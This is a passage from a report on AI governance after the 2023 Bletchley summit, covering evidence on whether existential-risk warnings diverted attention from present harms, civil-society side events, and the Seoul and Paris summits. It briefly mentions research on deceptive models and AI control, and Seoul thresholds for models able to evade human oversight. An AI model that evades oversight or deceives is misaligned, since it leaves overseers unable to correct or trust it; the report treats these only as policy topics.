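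### Searches and news coverage

An earlier attempt to check the distraction argument looked at behaviour instead of opinions. In late 2023, Grunewald compared several measures of attention before and after that spring's warnings about extinction. He worked in AI governance, said he was closer to the people worried about existential risk, and described each of his measures as weak by itself. Swoboda and colleagues rely partly on his analysis when they reject the argument.

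Grunewald used Google searches to estimate whether interest in existential risk raised or lowered interest in other subjects, controlling for general interest in AI. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a series normally varies), searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3 standard deviations and searches for Emily Bender by 0.4. Searches for copyright fell by 0.3, though the word covers much more than AI. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. Prominent critics also gained followers on Twitter faster than before.

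These figures are evidence against the idea that critics lost their audience, but weaker evidence about interest in the harms themselves. Bender was in the news partly because she was disputing the warnings, so some people who looked her up may have been interested in the dispute rather than in, say, how software scores loan applicants. Grunewald's model also assumed that no hidden cause affected several of the series at once, which he admitted was unrealistic.

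News coverage is a better measure. A larger study, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), examined 16,312 English-language articles that described negative effects of AI, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024.

| Type of risk | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and election manipulation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
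| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as abusive images | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

An article could fall under more than one heading. Existential risk was slightly more common in Europe, at 9 per cent. A language model sorted the articles, and Allaham and colleagues checked a sample and judged about 15 per cent of its labels clearly wrong. Errors on that scale could change the existential figure considerably, but they could hardly explain the sevenfold gap between it and the societal figure.

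Existential risk did not dominate the news by volume, although O'Donovan and colleagues refer to its prominence there. Volume is only part of prominence, because in these figures a front-page story about human extinction counts the same as a paragraph in the business section. The figures also combine nearly three years, so they can't show whether stories about discrimination became scarcer in May and June 2023, when a diversion of attention would have been easiest to see. Since then, coverage of several present-day harms has grown. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) summarises an OECD analysis that found more reporting on synthetic media, child safety, fraud and disruption to jobs.

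### Research papers

The closest thing to a test among professionals is a study of researchers. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers that ten leading AI conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Papers on AI safety rose from 34 (0.5 per cent of the total) to 1,282 (6.4 per cent), and papers on AI ethics rose from 318 to 1,213.

Ethics grew from 4.6 to 6.0 per cent of all papers while the conferences nearly tripled in size. In the large technical conferences, however, its share fell to 4.2 per cent in 2025, while that of safety reached 6.4 per cent. Silva, a critic of the AI safety movement, correctly stresses that safety has overtaken ethics, but this does not show that safety took anything from ethics, especially when the number of places for papers is growing so fast.

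More safety research does not mean more research on extinction. Silva defined safety narrowly, around highly capable systems and catastrophic risk, yet 72 per cent of the safety papers were about how models work internally, how to attack them to find their weaknesses, and how to train them to behave as intended. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers dealt mainly with controlling AI, deceptive models, tests for dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Much of the growth may reflect the spread of chatbots, whose makers need them to behave as intended.

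Silva's findings on the content of safety papers are more troubling for the field. Only 11 per cent mentioned any harm to people or social groups, eight mentioned race, and none named Black communities. This is partly because Silva normally classed work on social bias as ethics. But race was rare even in the 91 safety papers that tested models for harmful or untrustworthy output, where one would expect to find it. Judging by these numbers, officials who fund "safety" on the assumption that it covers discrimination will probably get very little research on discrimination.

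Safety and ethics researchers seldom write papers together or discuss each other's work. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) reports that 95.4 per cent of papers in the two fields did not engage with the other field.

### Grants

Grunewald also looked at funding. In August 2023, after the extinction statement, the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million to the Algorithmic Justice League and $1.1 million to DAIR. He acknowledged that foundations take months to decide on grants, so a change of priorities might not have shown up yet.

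Three years on, these donors' announcements don't show attention moving away from present harms. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* describes a five-year programme by ten American foundations, covering work, democracy, education, the arts and security. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists early recipients including TechEquity, which campaigns to hold the technology industry accountable, and Data & Society, a research institute. MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI by and for People* also records a $2 million grant to the AI Now Institute, one of the open letter's leading signatories. That grant is for work on national security and AI, so it isn't a clear gain for people facing unfair dismissal or wrongful loss of benefits.

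Money for AI safety has grown quickly as well. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* reports that Longview directed more than $60 million in 2025, over twice its 2024 figure. The $500 million over five years comes to $100 million a year, shared among ten foundations and many subjects besides present-day harms. Safety funding may well be pulling ahead, but the two sets of donors are largely separate, and the published grants, which leave out government spending, show no foundation moving money from one cause to the other.

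### Politicians and officials

Grunewald's evidence on policy has held up least well. He relied heavily on President Biden's executive order of October 2023 and its provisions on present-day harms. After the 2024 election the Trump administration began to dismantle those policies, as Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) recount in *Regulating AI*. The administration described them as barriers to innovation. Protections against present-day harms therefore lost out to the government's desire for faster growth, not to fear of extinction.

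Grunewald himself counted the Bletchley agenda as some evidence for the distraction argument. He gave it less weight than the executive order because an international meeting has good reason to focus on global dangers.

Migineishvili and colleagues studied the official reports of AI committees in 18 American states. Discrimination or toxic content appeared in 61 per cent of them. None discussed AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones, although 48 per cent of the research literature used for comparison did. About one report in six mentioned cyber-attacks, weapons or mass harm. Talk of extinction had not reached these committees, though it may have influenced other American policymakers.

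Industry and government were well represented on these panels, while fewer panels included unions or community groups. In New Jersey, 19 of the 35 outside participants came from industry. Companies thus had a large share of the seats even though extinction was not a topic, which suggests that ending the emphasis on existential risk would not by itself give unions a place.

Elected politicians show a similar pattern. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of about 500 local officials in 2022 and another 500 or so in May and June 2023, when warnings about extinction were at their height. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56 to 74 per cent. Across the surveys, 83 per cent expected more surveillance, 80 per cent supported stricter data privacy rules and 52 per cent favoured checking hiring software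 for bias. ChatGPT appeared between the two surveys, so the rise can't be attributed to the warnings, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the warnings put officials off regulating. However, these were county and town officials, who do not write national laws or summit agendas.

When national parliaments discuss AI and work, speakers propose investment more often than protection. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) searched 1.5 million speeches from 33 parliaments between 2023 and 2026 for discussion of AI and work. Such speeches became more common but still made up less than 1 per cent of the total in 2026. Of the responses speakers proposed, 55.2 per cent were to invest in AI or encourage its use, 21.8 per cent to regulate or restrict it, and 2.3 per cent to compensate workers. Governing parties, whose ministers attend the summits, leaned towards investment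 more than opposition parties did. The study looked only at discussion of work, so it doesn't show how much time parliaments gave to extinction. It does suggest that enthusiasm for AI is the main competitor to workers' protection in these debates.

The closest thing to testimony that attention was diverted from present harms in Britain comes from the House of Lords. ITPro's *The UK government's AI goals are being stifled by 'apocalyptic concerns'* reports that the Communications and Digital Committee, which had questioned Ian Hogarth in 2023, judged the government's approach too focused on a narrow view of AI safety and wanted more attention to realistic near-term risks. The committee's opinion deserves some weight because it had taken evidence from the people involved, but it did not measure any diversion of attention. It was also worried that Britain would miss an AI "goldrush", a concern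 that the unions behind the open letter did not share.

Critics of the Bletchley summit worried most that talk of existential risk would crowd present harms off official agendas and help companies capture regulation. Nobody has yet tested either claim. The summit's programme records what ministers discussed, but a test would also need some idea of what they would have discussed otherwise. That might come from draft agendas, notes of meetings with companies or ministers' diaries for the summer of 2023. The same papers could show whether any company asked for rules on future models instead of rules on its current products. The later AI summits offer a rougher check, since their hosts gave existential risk less room. If it had been keeping present-day harms off the agenda, those harms should have gained time.

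## What did the parallel events do, and what came of them?

People who thought the Bletchley agenda was too narrow ran three events in the week of the summit. The AI Fringe was meant to complement the summit, and the People's Summit for AI Safety was meant to oppose it. The AI and Society Forum was somewhere in between, because its organisers had spent the summer trying to widen the summit before they gave up and invited people to write an alternative agenda.

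| Event | Date and place | Organiser | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Fringe | 30 October – 3 November 2023, the British Library and other venues around Britain | Milltown Partners, with 23 other partners | Talks and panels open to the public |
| People's Summit for AI Safety | 30 October 2023, online | The Citizens, with allied campaign groups | A livestreamed discussion |
| AI and Society Forum | 31 October 2023, the Wellcome Collection in London | Promising Trouble | 18 sessions for about 150 people |

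### The AI Fringe

Milltown Partners is a communications consultancy. AIhub's *AI Fringe* (2023) describes the running of the Fringe as "completely independent" of the government's summit, but the two were on friendly terms. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, opened the Fringe on 30 October. In *Secretary of State speech to AI fringe*, she called such events "absolutely crucial" to making broader society's voices heard. On the eve of the summit she also spoke at a party at Google DeepMind's headquarters, according to a diary of the week by Gina Neff of the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy.

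The AI Fringe organisers' report lists 24 partners. They included Google DeepMind, Accenture, Barclays and Faculty, one of the companies the government had quoted when it announced the summit. The Ada Lovelace Institute, Mozilla and the Center for Democracy & Technology were also partners, but no trade union was. The list doesn't separate partners who paid from those who provided only a name or a speaker, so it doesn't show who funded the Fringe.

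Civil-society groups and companies took very different positions in their separate sections of the report. The civil-society groups wrote that voluntary codes like those suggested at Bletchley did not make companies put safety first. They wanted a law that would let regulators demand information about AI systems and place duties on the people who build and use them.

The companies also wanted the government to concentrate on the present. They wrote that talk of exceptional future scenarios drew attention away from AI's effects on daily life, and that ministers should address people's everyday concerns "to continue promoting AI adoption". Rights groups also used this distraction argument, but they wanted attention to present-day harms to lead to restrictions, while the companies hoped it would make the public more comfortable with their products. The companies added that the government should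 also make provision for existential risks.

### The AI and Society Forum

Rachel Coldicutt runs Promising Trouble, a British social enterprise that works on technology and community power. In October 2023 she said that she and others in civil society had spent months trying to make the summit broader and more transparent, and that they had clearly failed. In *AI Safety is a Social Problem*, Coldicutt (2023) argued that safety is mainly a matter of power and influence, and that whoever writes global rules for AI will gain a great deal of both. She expected the summit to be more about diplomacy and attracting business to Britain than about the details of governing technology.

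Her team offered 154 tickets, most of them free. According to the AI and Society Forum's booking page, they set aside blocks for different groups, including campaigners, funders and businesses, so that people missing from the Fringe and the summit could get in. The speakers included the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane and Mary Towers of the TUC, which had no seat at Bletchley. The sessions covered bias, borders, the justice system, worker organising and automation in schools, according to Coldicutt's *Let's Make AI Work for 8 Billion People Not 8 Billionaires* (2023). Ed Husic, then Australia's industry and science minister, came for an afternoon conversation.

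*What would an alternative AI Summit look like?* (Freeguard, 2023) describes a 45-minute workshop, run by Connected by Data, in which participants planned the summit they would have preferred. Connected by Data offered them twelve problems that a parliamentary committee had identified, including bias, privacy, the effect on jobs and existential risk, plus a few of its own. The participants added more, then chose five by vote: people power, equity, democracy, regulatory capture and economic growth. None of the five was on the committee's list.

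Existential risk, bias, privacy and work were all left off the alternative agenda. Given a free choice, the participants were more interested in who makes decisions about AI, and who profits from them, than in any particular harm. They had chosen to attend a campaigners' event, so their votes don't show what the public thinks, but the votes do suggest that a longer list of harms at Bletchley would not have satisfied these critics. The group working on regulatory capture wanted the government to publish a human-rights framework for AI, and the group working on democracy wanted a treaty on regulatory standards.

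### The People's Summit for AI Safety

The Citizens, the group that had investigated the government's taskforce, called its event an "antidote" to the official summit. Its press release, The Citizens' *AI Experts, Civil Society, Advocates and Tech Leaders*, named four areas of risk that it thought Bletchley was neglecting: privacy and online safety, jobs and monopoly, elections, and discrimination. The organisers made four demands:

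- real competition, which would break up monopolies in AI;
- regulation that put privacy and safety first;
- aggressive oversight to prevent discrimination;
- emergency measures by the big platforms against AI-made election disinformation.

Much of their material was about social media, including a report surveying harms on Meta's platforms. Cori Crider of Foxglove, a group that takes technology companies to court, cited the suicide of the teenager Molly Russell. A coroner had found that Instagram posts contributed to her death. These were present-day harms, but somewhat different from the dismissals and loan refusals in the open letter.

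On the summit's second day the group also bought digital advertisements that appeared on websites visited by people in and around Bletchley Park. They used AI-generated images, a technique the group wanted platforms to suppress, to accuse Rishi Sunak of letting technology platforms control him. The Citizens' *Advocates Target AI Safety Summit w/ Digital Ads* (2023) quotes the group's director, Clara Maguire, as saying that delegates should know that altered images were already targeting them.

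Three people connected with the People's Summit also took part in the official summit at Bletchley. Marietje Schaake, whom the press release quotes, chaired a session there, and Deborah Raji signed the statement by civil-society guests. The Citizens' *The People's AI Summit* lists Amba Kak, who runs the AI Now Institute, as a speaker, and she then spoke on the second day of the official summit. In *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak*, she asked what would happen to the AI systems already on sale, and "safety for whom?"

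Campaigners who feared extinction also worked outside the official meeting. The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise awareness of such risks, held a public briefing in London on 10 October with the AI company Conjecture and a Conservative MP. Campaign for AI Safety (2023) paid for a few billboards to call for a pause in building larger models and advertised a protest at Bletchley Park on 1 November.

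### The People's Panel on AI

During the week, Connected by Data organised a small citizens' jury at the Fringe. Tim Davies, who led the work, got the idea from a podcast about citizens' juries and the Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review, in which randomly chosen voters study a ballot proposal and write a summary for other voters. In September he circulated a rough note proposing a similar review of the AI summit. Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Progress Update* (2023) acknowledges that the jurors could not enter the invitation-only summit. They would have to judge it from webcasts and published statements, and learn about AI from the Fringe.

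Money and help came from the Mozilla Foundation, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Accelerate Programme for Scientific Discovery, and the Kavli Centre for Ethics, Science, and the Public. The organisers recruited twelve members of the public by lot from across England, so that the panel would not consist of people who already campaigned on the subject. Eleven completed the process, and a firm called Hopkins Van Mil facilitated it. Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI* sets out the stages:

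1. In the week before the summit, the members met on Zoom for two hours to learn about the project and its context.
2. They began their four days in London with a half-day on trust in AI, how it works and what happens to people's data.
3. On the second day they went to Fringe sessions, tried generative AI tools and talked one-to-one with scientists.
4. On the third they discussed what industry, universities, government and civil society should do, and wrote "postcards from the future" imagining that AI had gone well.
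5. On the last morning they reviewed the Fringe and the summit, and at 1.30 that afternoon they presented their recommendations.

The panel made seven recommendations, which Davies (2023), in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*, published the same day:

1. A global governing body for AI, in which citizens and impartial experts sit with governments and the global south takes part.
2. A British system of governance with citizens at the centre, who would make decisions with the government after hearing evidence from experts.
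3. A campaign to raise awareness of AI in schools, homes and workplaces, covering risks such as addiction to social media as well as opportunities.
4. A safe transition for workers, with training that employers might help to fund through a tax.
5. A continuing national conversation, for which the government would keep the panel going.
6. Inclusive collaboration on a vision of life in which AI serves human needs.
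7. Transparency at all times, for example through a "black box flight recorder" that would keep a model's secrets until something went wrong and investigators needed them.

At least four of the seven are about who takes part in decisions. The panel resembled the Forum's workshop in that respect, although the panel's members were picked by lot and knew little about AI at the start of the week. In their discussions, they also asked why Britain was not making stronger binding law when the European Union was.

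The panel's members were glad that speakers that week had covered jobs, education, elections and the creative industries, and that the Bletchley Declaration recognised the importance of safety. They wanted to hear more about current harms, especially from social media, and about the power of technologists. They also wanted more on practical safety systems "to address AI as a possible weapon of mass destruction". Connected by Data had helped to coordinate the open letter against the summit's focus, and the members had spent most of their time at an event meant to widen that focus. That setting may partly explain their interest in current harms. Their request for more on weapons went against the event's emphasis, so it is better evidence that informed members of the public would want a summit to cover both.

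Eleven people are too few to represent a country statistically, even if the organisers call them representative. Each member accounts for about nine percentage points of any proportion, and the members did not agree about everything. Such a panel can show what ordinary people conclude once they have had time to learn. Some members became less afraid of AI, according to a facilitator quoted in the Fringe's report.

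Connected by Data published an independent evaluation and its own account of the panel, which it says demonstrated the "feasibility, utility and value" of reviewing a summit in this way. The organisers showed that it was feasible by going from a rough note to a finished panel in about six weeks. Its usefulness to governments is harder to establish, because most of the people who showed interest in it were outside government. Antony Walker, deputy chief executive of the trade body techUK, told the members that theirs was the most important event of his week, and techUK asked some of them to open its ethics conference that December. Davies and three members later met more than 40 representatives of 11 businesses in finance, healthcare and utilities.

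The panel also continued after its week. It advised Public Voices in AI, a British research project that examined more than 300 studies of public attitudes and funded projects led by groups such as the Migrants' Rights Network, according to the project's own account. The University of Sheffield's *Improving AI is reliant on evidence that includes people's experiences and opinions* credits the panel with the idea of publishing the findings as an online comic. The fifth recommendation was therefore partly met, but universities and charities kept the panel going instead of the government.

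### Paris

Some of the same people organised the Participatory AI Research and Practice Symposium (PAIRS), which met online on 30 January 2025 and in Paris on 8 February, two days before the official summit opened. It discussed how to give the public a say in the design and governance of AI. Davies (2025), in *Participatory AI Research & Practice Symposium*, justified the event by arguing that the French government's stated focus on trust and the public interest required more public participation. The online session also covered "creative resistance" to harms from AI. The organisers' approach was less hostile than that of The Citizens, but PAIRS still describes the symposium as an independent and unofficial side event.

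France had offered side events closer ties to the AI Action Summit, which published a charter of criteria they had to meet for official recognition. The World Benchmarking Alliance, which ranks companies by their social and environmental conduct, held a free workshop on the summit's second day. In *WBA at the Paris AI Action Summit*, the organisers proposed to discuss how to hold "AI giants" to account when regulation vanishes, fails or does not exist.

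Critics who rejected the French government's enthusiasm for AI altogether held a counter-summit, in which the philosopher Éric Sadin took a leading part. They opposed the direction of governments' decisions about AI, whereas PAIRS was trying to change how governments make those decisions.

### New Delhi and Geneva

The parallel events in New Delhi in February 2026 were larger and better connected to the hosts. The Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies, rights groups, academics and investors, worked with a research centre at National Law University Delhi. The initiative's *MAP-AI at the India AI Impact Summit, 2026* reports that close to 300 academics and civil-society participants attended a forum on 16 February. More than 400 people, now including government and company representatives, attended the Multistakeholder Convening on AI Governance the next day. The cost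 of flights and hotels can keep small organisations out as effectively as an invitation list, and the organisers paid for four dozen experts from Africa, Asia, Latin America and other parts of what they call the "Global Majority" to travel to the summit.

The convening was an official satellite event of the summit and had platinum, gold, silver and bronze sponsorship levels. Its organisers held preparatory meetings in Oslo, Buenos Aires, Cape Town, Barcelona and Geneva, and published recommendations after the event.

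IT for Change, an Indian group that works on technology and social justice, was more critical. Its roundtable on 18 February brought together more than 40 organisations and individuals, mostly from the global south. They wanted to go beyond lists of forbidden uses ("red lines") and agree on "baselines", the political, economic and ecological conditions that any AI system should meet. IT for Change also took part in three consultations run by the summit's official working groups and, with the Australian government, organised a closed discussion of public control over data. Like Kak at Bletchley, its staff voiced their criticisms both inside and outside the official process.

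PAIRS held its second edition in New Delhi, after a preview in London on 15 January. AI Safety Connect, a series of meetings for people who work mainly on the risks of advanced AI, was also held there. Both sides of the Bletchley dispute now had regular gatherings alongside the AI summits.

That June, critics of the G7, the group of seven large rich democracies, held a counter-summit in Geneva with AI and inequality on the programme, according to Swissinfo's *Geneva G7 counter-summit debates perils of AI* (2026). The G7 is separate from the AI summits, and the protest came from an older movement against the economic policies of rich countries, which had taken up AI as one of its subjects. In July, Connected by Data and others ran a booth on public participation at AI for Good, a United Nations event in Geneva. Connected by Data's *PAIRS* describes the surrounding exhibition as full of "AI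 hype".

### Press coverage, official texts and invitations

The open letter got wider press coverage than an event was likely to get. Connected by Data records that the Financial Times covered it first and other outlets followed. Coverage of the People's Summit relied on articles by its organisers and speakers. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2023) carried The Citizens' own investigation of the taskforce, and Winter, an actor and film-maker who spoke at the event, wrote about it for the Big Issue. These articles brought the organisers' case to readers, but they are not evidence that journalists had independently decided it was important.

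There is little evidence that the parallel events influenced official texts. The Fringe's organisers were encouraged that the British government's response to its consultation on AI policy, published soon after the summit, dealt with discrimination, privacy, data protection and skills, all of which speakers had raised. But the government had already made fairness one of its principles in March 2023, before anyone had planned either event, and these topics are too general to show that the Fringe led ministers to say anything they had not already intended to say.

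The London events could not have changed the guest list at Bletchley, because the government had settled it by 31 October. No one has shown that any host invited a group because of a parallel event, though the London events might have affected invitations to later summits, which admitted far more people. Each host had its own reasons for making its summit larger, and the campaigners who got into New Delhi's consultations did so through an Indian process.

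The clearest result of the parallel events is the networks that lasted. The same small group of organisers worked on the open letter and the People's Panel, then on PAIRS in Paris, a webinar on participation in Africa, the second symposium in New Delhi and the booth in Geneva. After New Delhi, the Global Network Initiative's partners could call on a coalition of more than 80 organisations and experts that had endorsed an open letter on human rights in AI governance.

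These networks have little money of their own. The public account that PAIRS keeps on Open Collective, a website for raising and spending shared funds, had taken in £2,562.51 and spent none of it. The symposium has other costs, since Connected by Data pays at least one person who works on it. So whether such work continues depends on the budgets of a few charities, whereas governments back the official summits.

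### Do side events keep critics out of the main room?

A host accused of excluding people can point to a lively parallel event in its defence. Donelan came close to doing so when she praised the Fringe, and again when she answered an MP's question about the guest list by pointing to the meetings held beforehand. If Parliament and the press accept such an answer, a government can avoid inconvenient guests without political damage, and the organisers of the parallel event will have spent scarce time and money helping it do so.

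The parallel events in London seem to have been a response to actual or expected exclusion from the summit, not a cause of it. Coldicutt planned the Forum because her attempts to open up the summit had failed, and Davies designed the People's Panel on the assumption that its members would not get in. Without these events, unions and jurors would still have been excluded, and fewer people would have heard them. A parallel event can also reach ministers, as Husic's visit to the Forum showed. Some critics attended both the summit and a parallel event.

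The worry is more serious when the host approves the side event. The Global Network Initiative built its two days in New Delhi around themes drawn from the Indian government's own principles for the summit. This probably made it easier for officials to take part, but it also let the host help define what its critics would discuss. A charter like the French one also lets a government decide which outside events belong to its summit. PAIRS avoided this by remaining unofficial, but it had no claim on the government's attention as a result.

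Official recognition would be more useful if it obliged the host to reply. Governments could, for instance, promise to answer recognised events' recommendations in writing before ministers sign the summit's declaration. The events would then have to happen earlier. Donelan praised the Fringe on its first morning, before it had produced any recommendations, and the People's Panel presented its recommendations on Friday 3 November, the day after the leaders left Bletchley Park.

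## Did the Seoul and Paris summits give present-day harms more room?

The next two hosts widened the agenda. In May 2024 South Korea added innovation and inclusivity to safety. In February 2025 France gave the future of work its own strand of the programme and almost dropped existential risk. Present-day harms gained some of the freed space, but investment and economic growth gained more.

### Innovation and inclusivity in Seoul

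Yoon Suk Yeol, then South Korea's president, co-chaired a video session of world leaders with Rishi Sunak. In *Opening Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), he said that open research would bring growth and help with problems such as climate change. He used "inclusivity" to mean that everyone should enjoy AI's benefits "regardless of where they live and how much they earn". The risks he named were a deeper digital divide and fake news made with deepfakes.

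Inclusivity in this sense means access to AI, not protection from it. A woman whose benefits are wrongly stopped needs an official who has to check the decision, and wider access to AI would not give her one.

Leaders of ten countries and the European Union signed the Seoul Declaration, and the next day ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, reproduces both texts. The ministers called it "imperative to guard against the full spectrum of AI risks", including those from systems already in use. They encouraged organisations that build and use AI to prevent and remedy its harmful effects, but did not require them to.

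The words "bias" and "discrimination" do not appear in the Seoul texts, although governments had named bias at Bletchley. The ministers praised automated procedures in welfare and other public services without mentioning that these can wrongly exclude people. One signatory was India, where wrongful exclusions from Telangana's food-card program were already well known.

The ministers' most specific plans concerned severe risks. They wanted to identify thresholds beyond which a frontier model would be too dangerous without safeguards, for example because it could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon or evade human oversight. They hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

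### What the companies promised

Yoon and Sunak had written in a joint newspaper article that they would press companies to show how they assess risk, according to *South Korea and Britain host AI summit with safety top of agenda* (2024). Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Chinese firm Zhipu, then signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in a database of AI policy documents, sets out what each company undertook to do:

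1. Set thresholds at which a severe risk from one of its models would be intolerable, and explain how it chose them.
2. Assess its models before release and, where appropriate, during training, to see how close they come to a threshold.
3. Apply safeguards, such as changing how a model behaves or protecting it from theft.
4. Refuse to develop or release a model at all if the safeguards cannot keep the risk below the threshold.

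Each company had to publish a framework for doing this before the Paris summit. The last promise goes further than the testing agreement at Bletchley, where companies let governments examine their models but did not say what they would do if the results were bad. But each company chooses its own thresholds, with advice from its government "as appropriate", and can withhold sensitive commercial information. It must explain "how, if at all" it involves civil society and other outsiders in judging the risks, so a company could comply by saying that it involves nobody.

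The companies also agreed to help users recognise AI-generated sound and images and to prioritise research on risks to society. These promises cover only frontier AI. Elon Musk's xAI signed the commitments, but they did not specifically cover sexualised images of the kind its chatbot Grok later produced.

Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), but said they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

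### Reactions to Seoul

Six South Korean groups published a joint *Statement of Korean Civil Society on the 2024 AI Seoul Summit* (2024) the day before the summit. They included People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, a large campaign group, and Minbyun, a lawyers' association that hosts the text. The groups welcomed the idea of discussing AI's risks and did not complain about existential risk, but they objected to who was taking part and to the lack of enforceable rules.

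The groups wrote that the organisers had not invited civil-society groups critical of the government's AI policy and had not properly disclosed who was coming. They wanted all countries to discuss AI rules on equal terms instead of in "an elite club of a few developed countries". The "elite club" criticism fits the Seoul Declaration, whose ten national signatories were all rich, better than the ministers' statement, which Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Indonesia and the Philippines also signed. But the groups' main point about inclusion, that poor countries and marginalised people should help to govern AI and not just receive its benefits, applies to both texts.

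Observers in Britain thought the Seoul summit's agenda had improved more than its guest list. IFOW's *Reflections on the Seoul AI Summit*, by a researcher at the Institute for the Future of Work, reports that many speakers at a London discussion were pleased that the organisers had dropped "safety" from the summit's title, because this allowed more talk of known harms. It also reports that civil society had minimal representation and that companies sent lawyers instead of chief executives. In Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit review*, Matt Davies of the Ada Lovelace Institute said the shortage of unions and civil-society groups at Bletchley had "not necessarily been remedied".

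Adam Cantwell-Corn of Connected by Data, which had helped coordinate the open letter, was encouraged by the wider discussion of known harms. He also saw promise in an £8.5 million British grant programme on "systemic" safety, meaning AI's effects on society as a whole, because it could fund research on work, public services and market power. The programme's budget was less than a tenth of the taskforce's initial £100 million.

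Cantwell-Corn was much harsher about the commitments, which he called "a classic play by powerful industries" to avoid real regulation. Ima Bello of the Future of Life Institute, which fears that AI could cause human extinction, also saw an element of regulatory capture in them. She and Davies both compared AI with medicines, as the civil-society guests at Bletchley had. Davies argued that until regulators can keep a product off the market, companies have all the leverage because they can walk away.

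### The Paris programme and the public consultation

The French organisers divided the Paris summit into five streams: public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Henri Verdier, France's ambassador for digital affairs, had said after Seoul that governments should prepare for existential risk but also for everyday problems such as bias and threats to human rights. *Leaked*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, reports that Anne Bouverot, who led the preparations, called catastrophic risks "science fiction" and said there was no evidence for them.

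A group of French institutions and The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, ran two consultations before the summit. In one, which was online and open to everyone, participants proposed ways to shape AI to serve the public good and voted on each other's proposals. *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?* (2024), the report on the results, records 11,661 participants, 502 valid proposals and 121,325 votes, or about ten votes per participant. The organisers called a proposal popular if more than 60 per cent of votes were in favour, and controversial if 60 per cent or fewer were in favour and more than 15 per cent were against.

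Popular ideas included stronger laws, protection against job losses and teaching people about AI's biases. Participants also wanted limits on AI in fields such as recruitment and weapons. Another popular idea, backed by 34 proposals, was to monitor AI's spread and keep it under human control. One participant wrote, "control AI before it controls us". Proposals to ban AI altogether or use it to guide public policy were controversial. The participants chose to take part, so they do not represent the public, but their answers combined the concerns that the Bletchley agenda and its critics had separated.

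The other consultation gathered more than 200 experts from universities, non-profits, unions and scientific organisations, according to The Future Society's *Citizens and Experts Unite*. The organisers drew five priorities from the two consultations and attached specific requests, which *Consultations ahead of the AI Summit* lists. The table compares these with the declaration that governments signed in February, the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025).

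| What the consultations asked for | What the Paris statement contains |
|---|---|
| A scientific panel on AI risks, and ways for civil society and poorer countries to take part | Renewed support for a scientific panel and a global dialogue that the United Nations had already agreed to set up |
| A report card on companies' commitments, and clear thresholds for oversight | A note of the voluntary commitments made at earlier summits |
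| An international task force on disruption to jobs | A network of observatories to study AI's effects on work |
| Compulsory efficiency standards that auditors could check | An observatory on AI's energy use, with the International Energy Agency |
| A shared store of AI resources and a charter for public-interest AI | A platform and incubator for public-interest AI |

The statement covers every subject the participants raised but omits the two requests most likely to bind a company, compulsory efficiency standards and clear thresholds. Nick Moës, who runs The Future Society, still called the energy observatory an "important step forward" that matched his organisation's advice.

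### Work, environment and inclusion in the Paris statement

The Paris signatories wanted AI to improve working conditions and support "social dialogue", meaning talks between employers, unions and governments. Neither the Bletchley Declaration nor the Seoul texts had endorsed such talks, so this was a gain for the unions behind the open letter. The signatories also promised to avoid market concentration, which the letter had counted among present-day harms.

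The Paris statement presents the discussion of AI and energy as the first at any summit. That is slightly overstated, since the ministers in Seoul had already encouraged developers to use low-power chips and environmentally friendly data centres. But the Paris summit went beyond mentioning the subject in its statement, and also launched a Coalition for Environmentally Sustainable AI.

"Inclusive" has a broader meaning in the Paris statement than in Yoon's speech. It covers poorer countries' ability to build their own AI, and the signatories also wanted global discussion to cover human rights, gender equality, linguistic diversity and consumer protection. But the statement does not mention discrimination, biometric surveillance, policing or wrongful loss of benefits. The word "risks" occurs only once, in a promise to keep addressing threats to "information integrity", which mainly means disinformation.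 The signatories said little about the dangers that worried either rights groups or people who feared catastrophe.

Non-governmental bodies also signed, including the European consumer organisation BEUC, the AI company Hugging Face, and the Center for Democracy & Technology, which had signed the civil-society guests' statement at Bletchley. No trade union appears in the published list.

In *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, the Oxford scholars Tasioulas, Cofone and Green call the summit's statement a "welcome shift" from existential threats towards human rights, sustainability and, above all, the future of work. They are disappointed that democratic governments failed to agree on how to regulate AI.

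### Current AI

The Paris summit's main public-interest funding initiative was Current AI, a foundation that President Emmanuel Macron launched with several other governments, charities and companies. Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review* lists three tasks for it: widening access to good datasets, funding open-source tools that make AI more transparent, and measuring AI's social and environmental effects.

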